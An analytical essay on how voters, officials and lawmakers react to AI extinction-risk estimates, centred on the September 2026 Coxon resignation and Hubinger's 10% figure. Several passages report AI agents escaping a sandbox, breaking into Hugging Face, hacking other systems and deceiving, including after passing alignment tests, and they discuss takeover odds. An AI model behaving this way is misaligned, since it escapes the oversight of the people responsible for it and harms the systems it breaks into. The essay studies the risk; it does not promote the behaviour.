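Democrats and Republicans differ by less than 2 points on risk, which could easily be chance, while people aged 18 to 25 and those over 65 differ by 13 points. The parties differ by about 10 points over federal funding but by only 4 over industry funding, so they seem to disagree more about the government's role than about the danger. Hatz and colleagues found a similar pattern in their surveys of local officials.

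However, respondents may have understood "risky for society" differently, with one thinking of lost jobs and another of a Chinese cyberattack, and a question about extinction might have divided them. The survey also took place almost a year before an estimate of a 10% chance of extinction became national news in September 2026. Van Boven's experiment suggests that party leaders who take a position on that estimate could still divide voters who had largely agreed before.

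### Disliking the solution

People can also doubt an estimate because they dislike the policy that seems to follow from it. Campbell and Kay (2014) argued in *Solution Aversion* that this explains part of the scepticism about climate science among Republicans, whose values conflict with the most commonly proposed remedies.

Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, and then evaluated a policy for dealing with it. Some evaluated a carbon tax or another form of government regulation, while others evaluated a free-market policy, such as one based on new green technology. Among Republicans who read about regulation, 22% believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement claimed, compared with 55%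 of those who read about the free market. The type of policy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs about the temperature rise.

Similarly, in an experiment about violent break-ins, liberals who supported gun control were more likely to play down how often such break-ins happened when the proposed solution was to loosen gun laws.

If the forecast already describes what will happen, a rise of 3.2 degrees is equally likely whether or not anyone taxes carbon in response. But readers may have inferred something about the author from the policy. A statement that leads to a carbon tax sounds like the work of a liberal campaigner, and a Republican who distrusts such campaigners has some reason to doubt their figures. In another study, people trusted climate scientists less after reading that climate change required new policies or changes in behaviour. Solution aversion may therefore be partly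 a reaction to the messenger.

Some participants may also have used the question to object to the tax. If so, 22% understates belief among Republicans in that group, and paying for accurate answers might have raised the figure, as payments did in the experiments on motivated numeracy.

### Has the effect held up?

Campbell and Kay's experiments were small, with 120 to 188 people each, and the researchers called for larger samples. If 60 Republicans took part in the climate experiment, 30 in each group, then 22% would be about 7 people and 55% would be about 16 or 17. The 33-point gap would have a margin of error of about 23 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 10 to 56 points.

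Other research partly supports this. Graham Dixon of Ohio State University told the Niskanen Center about a study in which conservatives became more accepting of climate change after reading about free-market solutions. A companion paper by Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change strongly predicted support for climate policy, more so among Republicans than among Democrats. Doubt about the science could lead people to oppose the policy, but the paper notes that opposition to the policy could equally cause the doubt, and a correlation can't show which explanation is right.

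A remedy that seems more acceptable won't necessarily persuade people. *Support for climate change adaptation over climate change mitigation* reports two experiments that compared adaptation (preparing for the damage) with mitigation (reducing emissions). How strongly people preferred adaptation depended on their party and how the text presented adaptation.

The results from Voelkel and colleagues, who included Campbell, are a reason to doubt the size of the original effect. Among the most-cited published climate messages, the successful ones changed attitudes by 4 points at most, so a 33-point difference from changing the policy paragraph would be extraordinary. The most defensible view is that solution aversion exists in both parties but is probably much weaker than "55% against 22%" suggests.

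Different estimates of AI risk bring different remedies to mind. A legislator who hears that unemployment may rise thinks of retraining schemes, while one who hears "a 10% chance of extinction" may think of a halt to AI development, because the people who quote such figures often call for one. A legislator who thinks a halt would benefit China has a reason to want the 10% to be wrong, whereas someone who already wants to break up the technology companies may find it easy to believe.

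A forecaster could mention several remedies that the estimate might justify, such as independent testing, incident reports and limits on what AI systems can control. But a forecaster who thinks only a halt would reduce the risk shouldn't offer a milder remedy just to get the estimate accepted, because a minister would then believe the estimate and spend money on something the forecaster thinks wouldn't help.

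### Dial tests with liberals and conservatives

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, comes from a small commissioned study of how Americans react to messages about AI risk. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which lines they like. Engagious ran one round in late July and another in August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

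The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Both groups may have been judging the men's motives, with liberals hearing an admission and conservatives a sales pitch, but party or a general dislike of the three men could also explain the difference.

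The second script dropped the executives and described an OpenAI model that had escaped its sandbox, hacked others and used deception. Engagious calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts AI models and data online. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that both conservatives and liberals who would have regarded catastrophic risk as conjecture now found it plausible.

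The summary gives no scores or group sizes, and participants were not randomly assigned to scripts. The second script also differed in other ways. For example, it admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. So the incident may explain most of the better reception, or only some of it. Focus groups are good for discovering objections that researchers hadn't thought of, but they can't show how many voters share them.

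A real incident is also a better argument than a famous messenger. An AI system's escape from a sandbox is direct evidence that containment can fail, whoever reports it. But it doesn't provide a probability of catastrophe, and listeners who are reminded of *The Terminator*, as some of these were, may go from thinking the risk is negligible to thinking it is far higher than the forecaster does.

The groups also produced some evidence against a strong form of solution aversion. In the first round, participants supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The list in the second script included government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch". Conservatives accepted these more readily than "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men worried that regulation would bind the United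 States but not China, and most of those men favoured a binding international agreement. An official may therefore support a safeguard without accepting the estimate behind it.

### Jobs and children against extinction

Some campaigners conclude that they should talk about extinction less, or not at all. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case, giving three psychological reasons why the subject fails to engage people: reminders of death make people defensive, most people underestimate exponential growth, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover, which makes one hard to picture. These ideas come from research on other subjects, such as cancer care and advertising.

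An October 2025 study of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs and children did best and existential risk did worst overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth of the six.

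This method, maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly, but its scores are only relative. One theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive, so the result doesn't show that messages about extinction have no effect or put people off. The researchers also didn't observe whether anyone signed a petition, or ask how probable participants thought each danger was. Three of the four researchers work for organisations that campaign or do policy work on AI, and the fourth works for a communications agency. They are open about their interest in mobilising the public.

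Climate research offers similar evidence. *More than scientists* describes a study by Hine and colleagues of 60 messages about adapting to climate change. Among people who dismissed the subject, messages about local effects that never mentioned climate change were particularly good at persuading them to prepare.

The main objection is that concern about jobs may not lead to action on extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues expect it to, because voters who care about AI in everyday life will demand rules that also reduce the larger risks. That might be true of a law requiring companies to report serious incidents, which would cover both everyday harms and the larger risks, but not of retraining schemes, which do nothing about loss of control. Campaigners may reasonably start with whatever their audience cares about, but if a minister asks a forecaster about extinction, the forecaster still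 has to answer the question.

The film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war to a huge American television audience in 1983, seems to be a counterexample, since it raised public concern about a catastrophe that had never happened. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima, and that millions of them had lived through the Second World War. On this view, an extinction estimate raises concern only if people can connect it to a comparable experience, which fits the reaction to the Hugging Face story.

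### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is one of the few studies that measured people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe before and after they heard the case for it. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys.

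The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The effect depended on how much people said they already knew about the subject.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
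| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answer, and both lowered it. If each had been equally likely to raise or lower it, both would have lowered it one time in four, so this is hardly evidence that the event makes experts less worried. The difference between experts and newcomers is harder to attribute to chance. If experts had been as likely as newcomers to raise their answer, the probability that none of the ten would do so is 0.4^10, or about 1 in 10,000.

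That difference does not show that the argument was weak. Experts had presumably already heard it and taken it into account, so hearing it again shouldn't have changed their estimates. Newcomers were hearing it for the first time, from one of its most practised advocates. Their confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience.

The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending an hour in a room with people who shared the speaker's concern. Some attendees may have felt they ought to report a higher number, although the surveys were anonymous. Those who found the talk unconvincing may have been more likely to leave without answering the second survey. The study asked about earlier exposure only after the event, when people whose views had just changed might have underestimated how much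 they had known before. Soares is both the speaker and a co-author of the paper, so he has an interest in the result.

The audience was also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so the answers are conditional estimates, and the audience's overall p(doom) may be lower.

A randomised study of climate messages supports the finding that newcomers change their views most. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* randomly assigned 10,527 people to read about the scientific consensus or not. The message worked better on people who had not come across it before, including people on the political right and people with little trust in climate scientists. It improved participants' knowledge of what scientists think (*d* = 0.47), but it changed their own beliefs about climate change only slightly (*d* = 0.06 to 0.10) and did not directly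 increase their support for public action. An official who hears for the first time that many AI researchers give at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction may likewise remember the figure correctly but keep much the same beliefs and vote much as before.

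## September 2026: a percentage reaches Washington

In the second week of September 2026, the American president, Congress and much of the public saw an estimate of extinction risk in the news, along with a resignation, a summer of AI security incidents and an approaching election. In an experiment, researchers would have controlled what else people read.

### What Coxon and Hubinger wrote

On the evening of 8 September, California time, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a language model. He wrote of the two companies, "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." In another of his seven posts, he wrote that AI's builders sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end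 of the decade", and he denied that this was a marketing stunt. He said many executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but told him in private that they were afraid.

Coxon argued that both companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not accuse either company of faking that work.

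He also gave no probability, only "could", which the officials in Wark's survey most often read as 50%. Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as people intend, gave a number. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces his post. Hubinger called Coxon correct and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He thought Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet "to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one.

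Hubinger named an event, gave a time period and marked the figure as his own opinion, which is more than most people do when they quote a p(doom). However, he gave no upper limit for the figure and didn't explain how he reached it.

According to Maxwell, he also considers the risk from existing models low and worries about later systems that could improve themselves. Anthropic's August safety report had also rated the risk of catastrophe from an AI doing research by itself as low, though the company was less confident of this than before. An official could therefore truthfully report either that Anthropic thinks the risk is low or that one of its senior scientists puts it above 10%. The claims concern different systems and periods, but few people who quote one will mention that.

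### Reasons for setting it aside

On 10 September, reporters asked President Trump about the warnings. "No, I don't have any," he said of concerns about extinction (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). On Truth Social, he called the AI threat to humanity "a HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He gave no argument in either statement about how likely extinction was.

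*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes an anonymous senior Democrat, the party's leading member on a House or Senate committee, who said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The lawmaker added that people who arrive with extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. A politician who treats a high estimate as proof of a bad forecaster cannot learn of a high risk from anybody, though suspicion of such forecasts is understandable because plenty of people have predicted the end of the world.

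Trump's other answer was about China. He said that if America didn't win at AI, "we're going to be put in a very bad position", and he estimated its lead at about a year. This is an argument about what America would lose by slowing down, and someone who accepted Hubinger's figure could make it too. By Coxon's account, Anthropic already reasons in much this way, since its staff understand the danger but carry on because they think nobody else would be as responsible. The China argument is strongest if an American slowdown would leave the danger almost unchanged because Chinese laboratories would press ahead. It is much weaker if the two countries could slow down together, and they were preparing for a summit that month. Trump also flatly denied the risk, so his replies don't show how high a probability would make him accept a smaller lead.

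Several Republicans doubted the companies' motives, a risk for any messenger with a stake in the answer. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts* (Prior, 2026) quotes Representative Troy Downing of Montana, who saw "a false sense of urgency". Downing argued that any executive predicting doom could stop the work in their own company, so "there's something else going on there". Representative Brad Knott of North Carolina distrusted large companies that want "to leverage big government to suppress competition".

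These doubts apply more to the executives than to Coxon. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had both called for a slower pace by then, and their companies could probably afford to comply with rules that smaller rivals could not. Coxon had left the industry and, according to Solender, given up his equity. One answer to Downing's argument is that a company that stops alone gives its place to a competitor. That explains why an honest executive might ask for a law, but it doesn't show that any particular executive is honest.

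The political scientist Ian Bremmer questioned Coxon's experience instead. In a reply reproduced in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), he expressed surprise that anyone could be so sure after six weeks in a job. According to other accounts, Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months. He had also worked at OpenAI before that. Bremmer's objection somewhat weakens Coxon's claims about Anthropic, but it doesn't apply to Hubinger, who runs a research area there.

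The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, described the warnings as fear of data centres and of change, dressed up in well-written tweets. He thought that competition, cooperation within the industry and open communication with the government would deal with the risks. Michael also had a stake in the matter. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the company had sued, and Michael's department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers. An official who discounts Hubinger because Anthropic pays him has similar reasons to discount Michael.

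Other critics attacked the number itself, mainly because nobody has data on extinctions caused by AI. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, adds that most journalists and other non-technical people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's title will assume it is an expert estimate.

Some on the left had a different complaint. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds it suspicious that the executives spoke up just as people of all parties were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. Lennard may be right about the timing, but it has no bearing on the probability. One small piece of evidence on whether the warnings crowded out other subjects is that the only AI-related bill House Speaker Mike Johnson scheduled for the following week was about data centres.

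### A diagnosis without an agreed remedy

Coxon wrote that a solution might need "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", but Forlini (2026) still complained that he had failed to say what anyone should do. The prospect of such a ban gives many people a reason to hope that the estimate is wrong.

Amodei's response was unusual because he accepted the estimate's premise but rejected the remedy. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he raised much the same fears as Coxon but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) compares the two texts and concludes that the dispute was only over who should be in control, not over the danger. A decision-maker can therefore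 reject an unwelcome policy without disputing the estimate. Amodei's position can at least be debated, because anyone can ask whether pacing would reduce a risk above 10% by enough.

### The lawmakers who wanted rules

By 11 September, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wrote, "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously." Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the commerce committee, called Coxon's posts "scary as hell".

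The proposals varied a great deal:

- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act later that month. It has not become law, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).
- Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had a bill requiring developers to build in a "kill switch" that a person can operate. Moran also wrote that "we need AI to flourish".
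- Representatives Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, proposed standards that would let organisations identify every AI agent on their networks, monitor it and cut it off.
- Cruz was drafting a bill on catastrophic risks with the Republican leader in the Senate, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.
- Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wanted a select committee on AI. The anonymous sceptic liked this idea too, since such a committee could "do that work for me".

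Most of these ideas respond to events that had already happened. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and Anthropic had reported break-ins by its own models about a week later. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI questions about the Hugging Face incident. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chairs the House's AI task force, spoke of "warning shots" and of avoiding "a Chernobyl moment". Supporting these ideas does not require believing that extinction is 10% likely. A kill switch that worked would be worth having even if the probability were far lower, and cybersecurity specialists who would not predict the future still wanted tighter controls. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* quotes one of them, Artem Dinaburg, who thought better security practice was the more attainable place to start. Participants in Engagious's dial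 tests had likewise supported specific safeguards whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

Members of Congress were slower to act than to make statements. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and its Republican leaders showed little urgency. Many Democrats talked about what they would do in 2027 if they won a majority. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that Johnson preferred a "partnership" with the companies. In the Senate, OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the talks in Cruz's committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that they would let the industry police itself. Representative Ralph Norman, a South Carolina Republican, thought the subject "too complex" for a bill that year.

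The two parties also showed signs of drifting apart on a risk that their voters had rated almost identically a year earlier. Most of the lawmakers calling for action were Democrats, and the Republican president had called the danger a hoax. Obernolte, an ally of Trump, said he believed the president had been attacking excessive regulation, not all oversight. Trump's post was vague enough to allow that reading, so Obernolte could support new rules without contradicting him.

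### "Within the next decade" becomes "by 2030"

Journalists changed Hubinger's estimate even though it was only ten words long. The headline of Maxwell's article drops "more than" and gives a flat 10%. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* runs his two sentences together, so the percentage becomes the chance that AI *could* kill everyone, when he meant the chance that it will.

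The most consequential change was to the date. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes "within the next decade" correctly, but a few paragraphs later refers to a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity "by 2030". That date probably came from Coxon's "end of the decade", which *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) also took to mean 2030. *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) merges the two statements completely and attributes to Coxon a number he never stated. The Korea Daily made the opposite swap and reported that Coxon had warned of death within a decade.

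Ten years from Hubinger's post is September 2036. The end of 2030 is about 4.3 years away from it. If the risk is constant, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 is

1 − 0.90^(4.3/10) ≈ 4.4%

Someone who believes "10% by 2030" is assuming an annual risk of about 2.4% instead of 1.05%. At that rate, the chance over the full decade would be about 22%, so the mistake more than doubles the estimate. The error is even larger if the danger grows as systems improve. In the earlier example of a risk that starts at 0.2% a year and rises after five years, the chance by the end of 2030 would be under 1%.

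Motivated reasoning is a poor explanation for Shendruk's mistake, because the article attacks the estimate and Shendruk had no wish to make it more frightening. The correct words were also on the same page. Two similar phrases, "the next decade" and "the end of the decade", were circulating that week, and Shendruk replaced one with the other. The mix-up would have been much harder to make if Hubinger had written "before September 2036".

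The mistake will also let sceptics quote "10% by 2030" as a failed prediction if humanity is still here in January 2031. That would be a weak argument even if Hubinger had made that prediction, since he would have been giving humanity up to a 90% chance of surviving.

### New York City, 5 October

On 5 October, the New York City Council held a hearing on a package of AI bills from its speaker, Julie Menin, the first hearing since 2022 for all 51 members together. Coxon attended voluntarily. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI and now head of the AI Futures Project, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, attended under subpoena, which makes it harder to accuse those two of seeking publicity.

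Coxon now went further than "could", testifying that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs" and that this "could end in human extinction". Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports both statements. By then, council members who had followed the news since September had heard at least five claims that sounded like competing answers to the same question.

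| Speaker | Event | Probability | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, 8 September | AI kills everyone | "could" | by the end of the decade |
| Hubinger, 9 September | AI kills all humans | above 10% | next ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, that week | AI wipes out humanity | 10% is "not unreasonable" | within a decade |
| Coxon, 5 October | humanity loses control of AI | above 50% | not stated |
| Turner, 5 October | AI takeover | about 33% | not stated |

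Coxon's 50% and Hubinger's 10% don't conflict. If the chance of losing control is 50%, and one loss of control in five ends in extinction, then the chance of extinction by that route is 10%. Turner may disagree with Coxon, or may mean something more drastic by "takeover" than Coxon means by losing control. Coxon also attached a condition, "on the current path", so his figure might fall if the council and other governments acted. Someone who wanted to dismiss all the witnesses could say that their numbers ranged from 10% to over 50%, but those numbers are for different events.

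Gioino reports that representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how large the risk was. They may have been honest, because a company can't calculate the risk from its alignment tests if those tests don't detect the danger. Kokotajlo testified that the industry's ability to notice misbehaving models was poor and getting worse. He said the agents that broke into Hugging Face had scored reasonably well on OpenAI's alignment tests, and that the company took days to find out what they had done.

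But the former employees gave a judgement despite the same gaps in the evidence, as had Hubinger, who works for one of the four companies. A company that gives no figure can't be shown to have been wrong, which is a comfortable position, as Piercey found with accountants. The council therefore had high estimates from people who had left and none from the companies that hold the internal evidence. Turner had left Google DeepMind in June over a Pentagon contract he opposed, which gave any member who wanted to discount his figure a reason to do so.

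### How much the number mattered

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and the first had 169 million views by 13 September. paddo gives about 6 million views for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026, though both were safety researchers with a similar message. paddo credits the difference to Coxon's colleagues. Current employees had kept quiet after earlier resignations, but this time Hubinger agreed in public and gave a figure, and two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called the account "broadly accurate".

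That explanation is plausible, but the three resignations differ in too many other ways to prove it. Coxon resigned less than two months after the Hugging Face break-in, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. paddo is probably right that this was an ordinary press embargo, but a planned launch would still have helped the posts spread.

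Estimates without a resignation had attracted less notice. Amodei's 10% to 25% was already public, and Hinton had given CNN 10% to 20% only weeks earlier, but neither estimate led members of Congress to demand a special session. So neither a number nor a resignation had been enough on its own. Perhaps the combination mattered, or perhaps either would have been enough after that summer's incidents. One case isn't enough to tell, because Hubinger's reply followed Coxon's warning within a few hours.

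Some of the political response would have happened anyway. Sanders was already drafting a pause bill, according to paddo. More than 1,300 AI workers had signed a letter in July asking the government for ways to slow development deliberately, and Altman and Amodei added their own calls in the days after Coxon's posts. The bills from that September therefore can't all be attributed to the "10%" estimate. Trump's reply also doesn't prove that percentages backfire, since he might have dismissed a warning without a number just as quickly.

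Researchers could find out with an email experiment like Schiff and Schiff's. They could write to several thousand state legislators about Coxon's resignation, include Hubinger's figure in a random half of the emails, and then ask every recipient how likely they think extinction is and which bills they would support. The experiment would need legislators who had not followed the story, and there are fewer of them after 169 million views.

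## When an estimate deserves to be discounted

Some critics of Hubinger's 10% argued that nobody has good enough grounds for a probability of this kind, high or low. Their argument doesn't depend on who employs him or on what anybody would like to be true. If they are right, an official who ignores such figures is practicing warranted discounting, which means giving an estimate little weight because its basis is weak, whatever the number is. The fullest version of the argument is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by two Princeton computer scientists.

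### The case against the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept in principle that one can put a probability on a one-off event, and they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander's defence of the practice in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. They object that governments may act on estimates of AI risk in particular. Unlike someone betting on the Kentucky Derby, a government that acts on a forecast owes an explanation to the people who bear the burden. So they ask how a forecaster could persuade a sceptic.

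Most risk forecasters count similar past cases, known as a reference class. A car insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different group of drivers might change its estimate by a tolerable 20%. The choice is harder in politics. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock gives the example of whether Greece would leave the euro, where one could count failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

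A forecaster with no past cases to count can sometimes work from a theory. Nobody has watched an asteroid ruin a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size rises, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and destroy the world's harvests. There is no comparable theory of AI. Some researchers estimate the computing power that human-level AI will need by assuming it must match the brain's, but that assumption is much shakier than the physics of asteroids and has no bearing on loss of control. Gold draws a similar contrast between AI forecasters and epidemiologists in the COVID-19 pandemic, who had earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms to go on.

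That leaves judgement, which differs widely from person to person. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together AI experts and superforecasters, who spent months trying to change each other's minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures that look like zero on the published graph. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found no quantitative models, only speculation that anyone might offer.

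People sometimes trust a forecaster whose reasoning they can't follow because the forecaster has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor think a track record can't reveal the error that matters most here, which is overestimating very small risks. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The second would give a one-in-a-million danger a probability 10,000 times too high. If true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, the floor affects only one forecast in a hundred, and it barely changes the score on that one. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more harshly than the Brier score does, the expected gap between the two forecasters' averages is around 0.01², or 0.0001. The random noise in an average of *N* scores is about √(0.1/*N*). That noise has to be well below the gap for an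 assessor to be 95% likely to see the better forecaster come out ahead, which takes about a hundred million forecasts, or about a trillion with the Brier score.

Estimates of AI risk may be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. Logarithmic scoring can also push estimates up. It gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster is safer with a higher number.

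Narayanan and Kapoor's last premise is that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think a ban on openly releasing powerful AI models would hurt companies and users who benefit from the models, and that a forecaster's hunch is not a good enough reason to give those people. They therefore place the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction, which is why they examine only the ways in which estimates may be too high.

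They still want governments to adopt policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible, and they accept forecasts of nearer milestones, such as test scores or effects on jobs. The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) reports that they did not answer Hubinger's figure directly, but published an essay arguing that efforts to give AI the right goals need backing from human oversight, AI-assisted defence against AI attacks, and plans for restoring infrastructure afterwards.

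### Replies

The claim about track records is too strong. The figure of a hundred million comes from testing the two forecasters on different questions, almost none of which could reveal the error. An assessor who suspects a forecaster of exaggerating rare dangers can use a test made up entirely of rare dangers. If the forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true odds are one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen. If the true odds were 1%, there would be only about a 5% chance that none happened (0.99^300). However, a forecaster could pass this test on volcanoes and bank failures and still be very poor at estimating AI risk.

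Probabilities for nearer events can also show where two people disagree. Suppose one adviser puts extinction from AI at 0.1% and another at 10%, and a minister trusts them equally. The minister asks each how likely it is that an AI-assisted attack will black out a national power grid within two years, and they answer 1% and 60%. If the attack happens, the minister should favour the second adviser's view of AI by 60 to 1. If it doesn't, the odds favour the first by 99 to 40. The advisers would be much harder to compare if they had only said "unlikely" and "a real concern". The method works only if each adviser's estimates for the grid and for extinction come from the same picture of AI.

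So far, the evidence for that link is poor. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Forecasters' accuracy on them was almost unrelated to their views on the long-term risks. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since the results can't yet help anyone choose between 3% and 0.38%. But Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that officials who use any of these estimates should prefer the superforecasters'. The results for AI weaken that advice, because superforecasters, who gave the lower estimates of danger, underestimated AI progress more than domain experts did. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four AI measures, superforecasters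 gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts gave them 24.6%.

A government that rejects every estimate still has to make decisions. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander criticises people who argue that nobody has any idea how AI will go and that it will therefore be fine. Narayanan and Kapoor don't argue this, but their rule can have the same effect. If the £1 billion safeguard that would prevent a £50 billion loss has no other benefit, it isn't worth having when the risk is negligible, so the rule rejects it whether the probability is 0.01% or 40%. A minister who followed the rule would make the same choice as one who was sure the risk was zero. A reader who commented on the essay wanted governments to also check that their policies would help if the risk were high.

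Narayanan and Kapoor also make judgements about probability. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which compares two probabilities that have no reference class either. When Lina Khan, then the head of America's Federal Trade Commission, called herself optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times what they would call optimistic, which puts their own threshold for optimism at roughly 0.015%. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describes AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, not as a potentially superintelligent being. Anyone who accepts that description has accepted, without seeing a figure, that a takeover is very unlikely.

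People can also check reassuring words against events, though this is harder. In October 2026, Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* reviewed the psychologist's statements since 2019. By Alexander's account, Pinker guessed in 2022 that larger models would not overcome their simple reasoning mistakes, and doubted in 2023 that AI would improve exponentially. Later models stopped making those mistakes and kept improving quickly. Alexander is an opponent of Pinker's and chose the quotations. Also, "I doubt" leaves more room to argue about how wrong Pinker was than a stated 10% would have.

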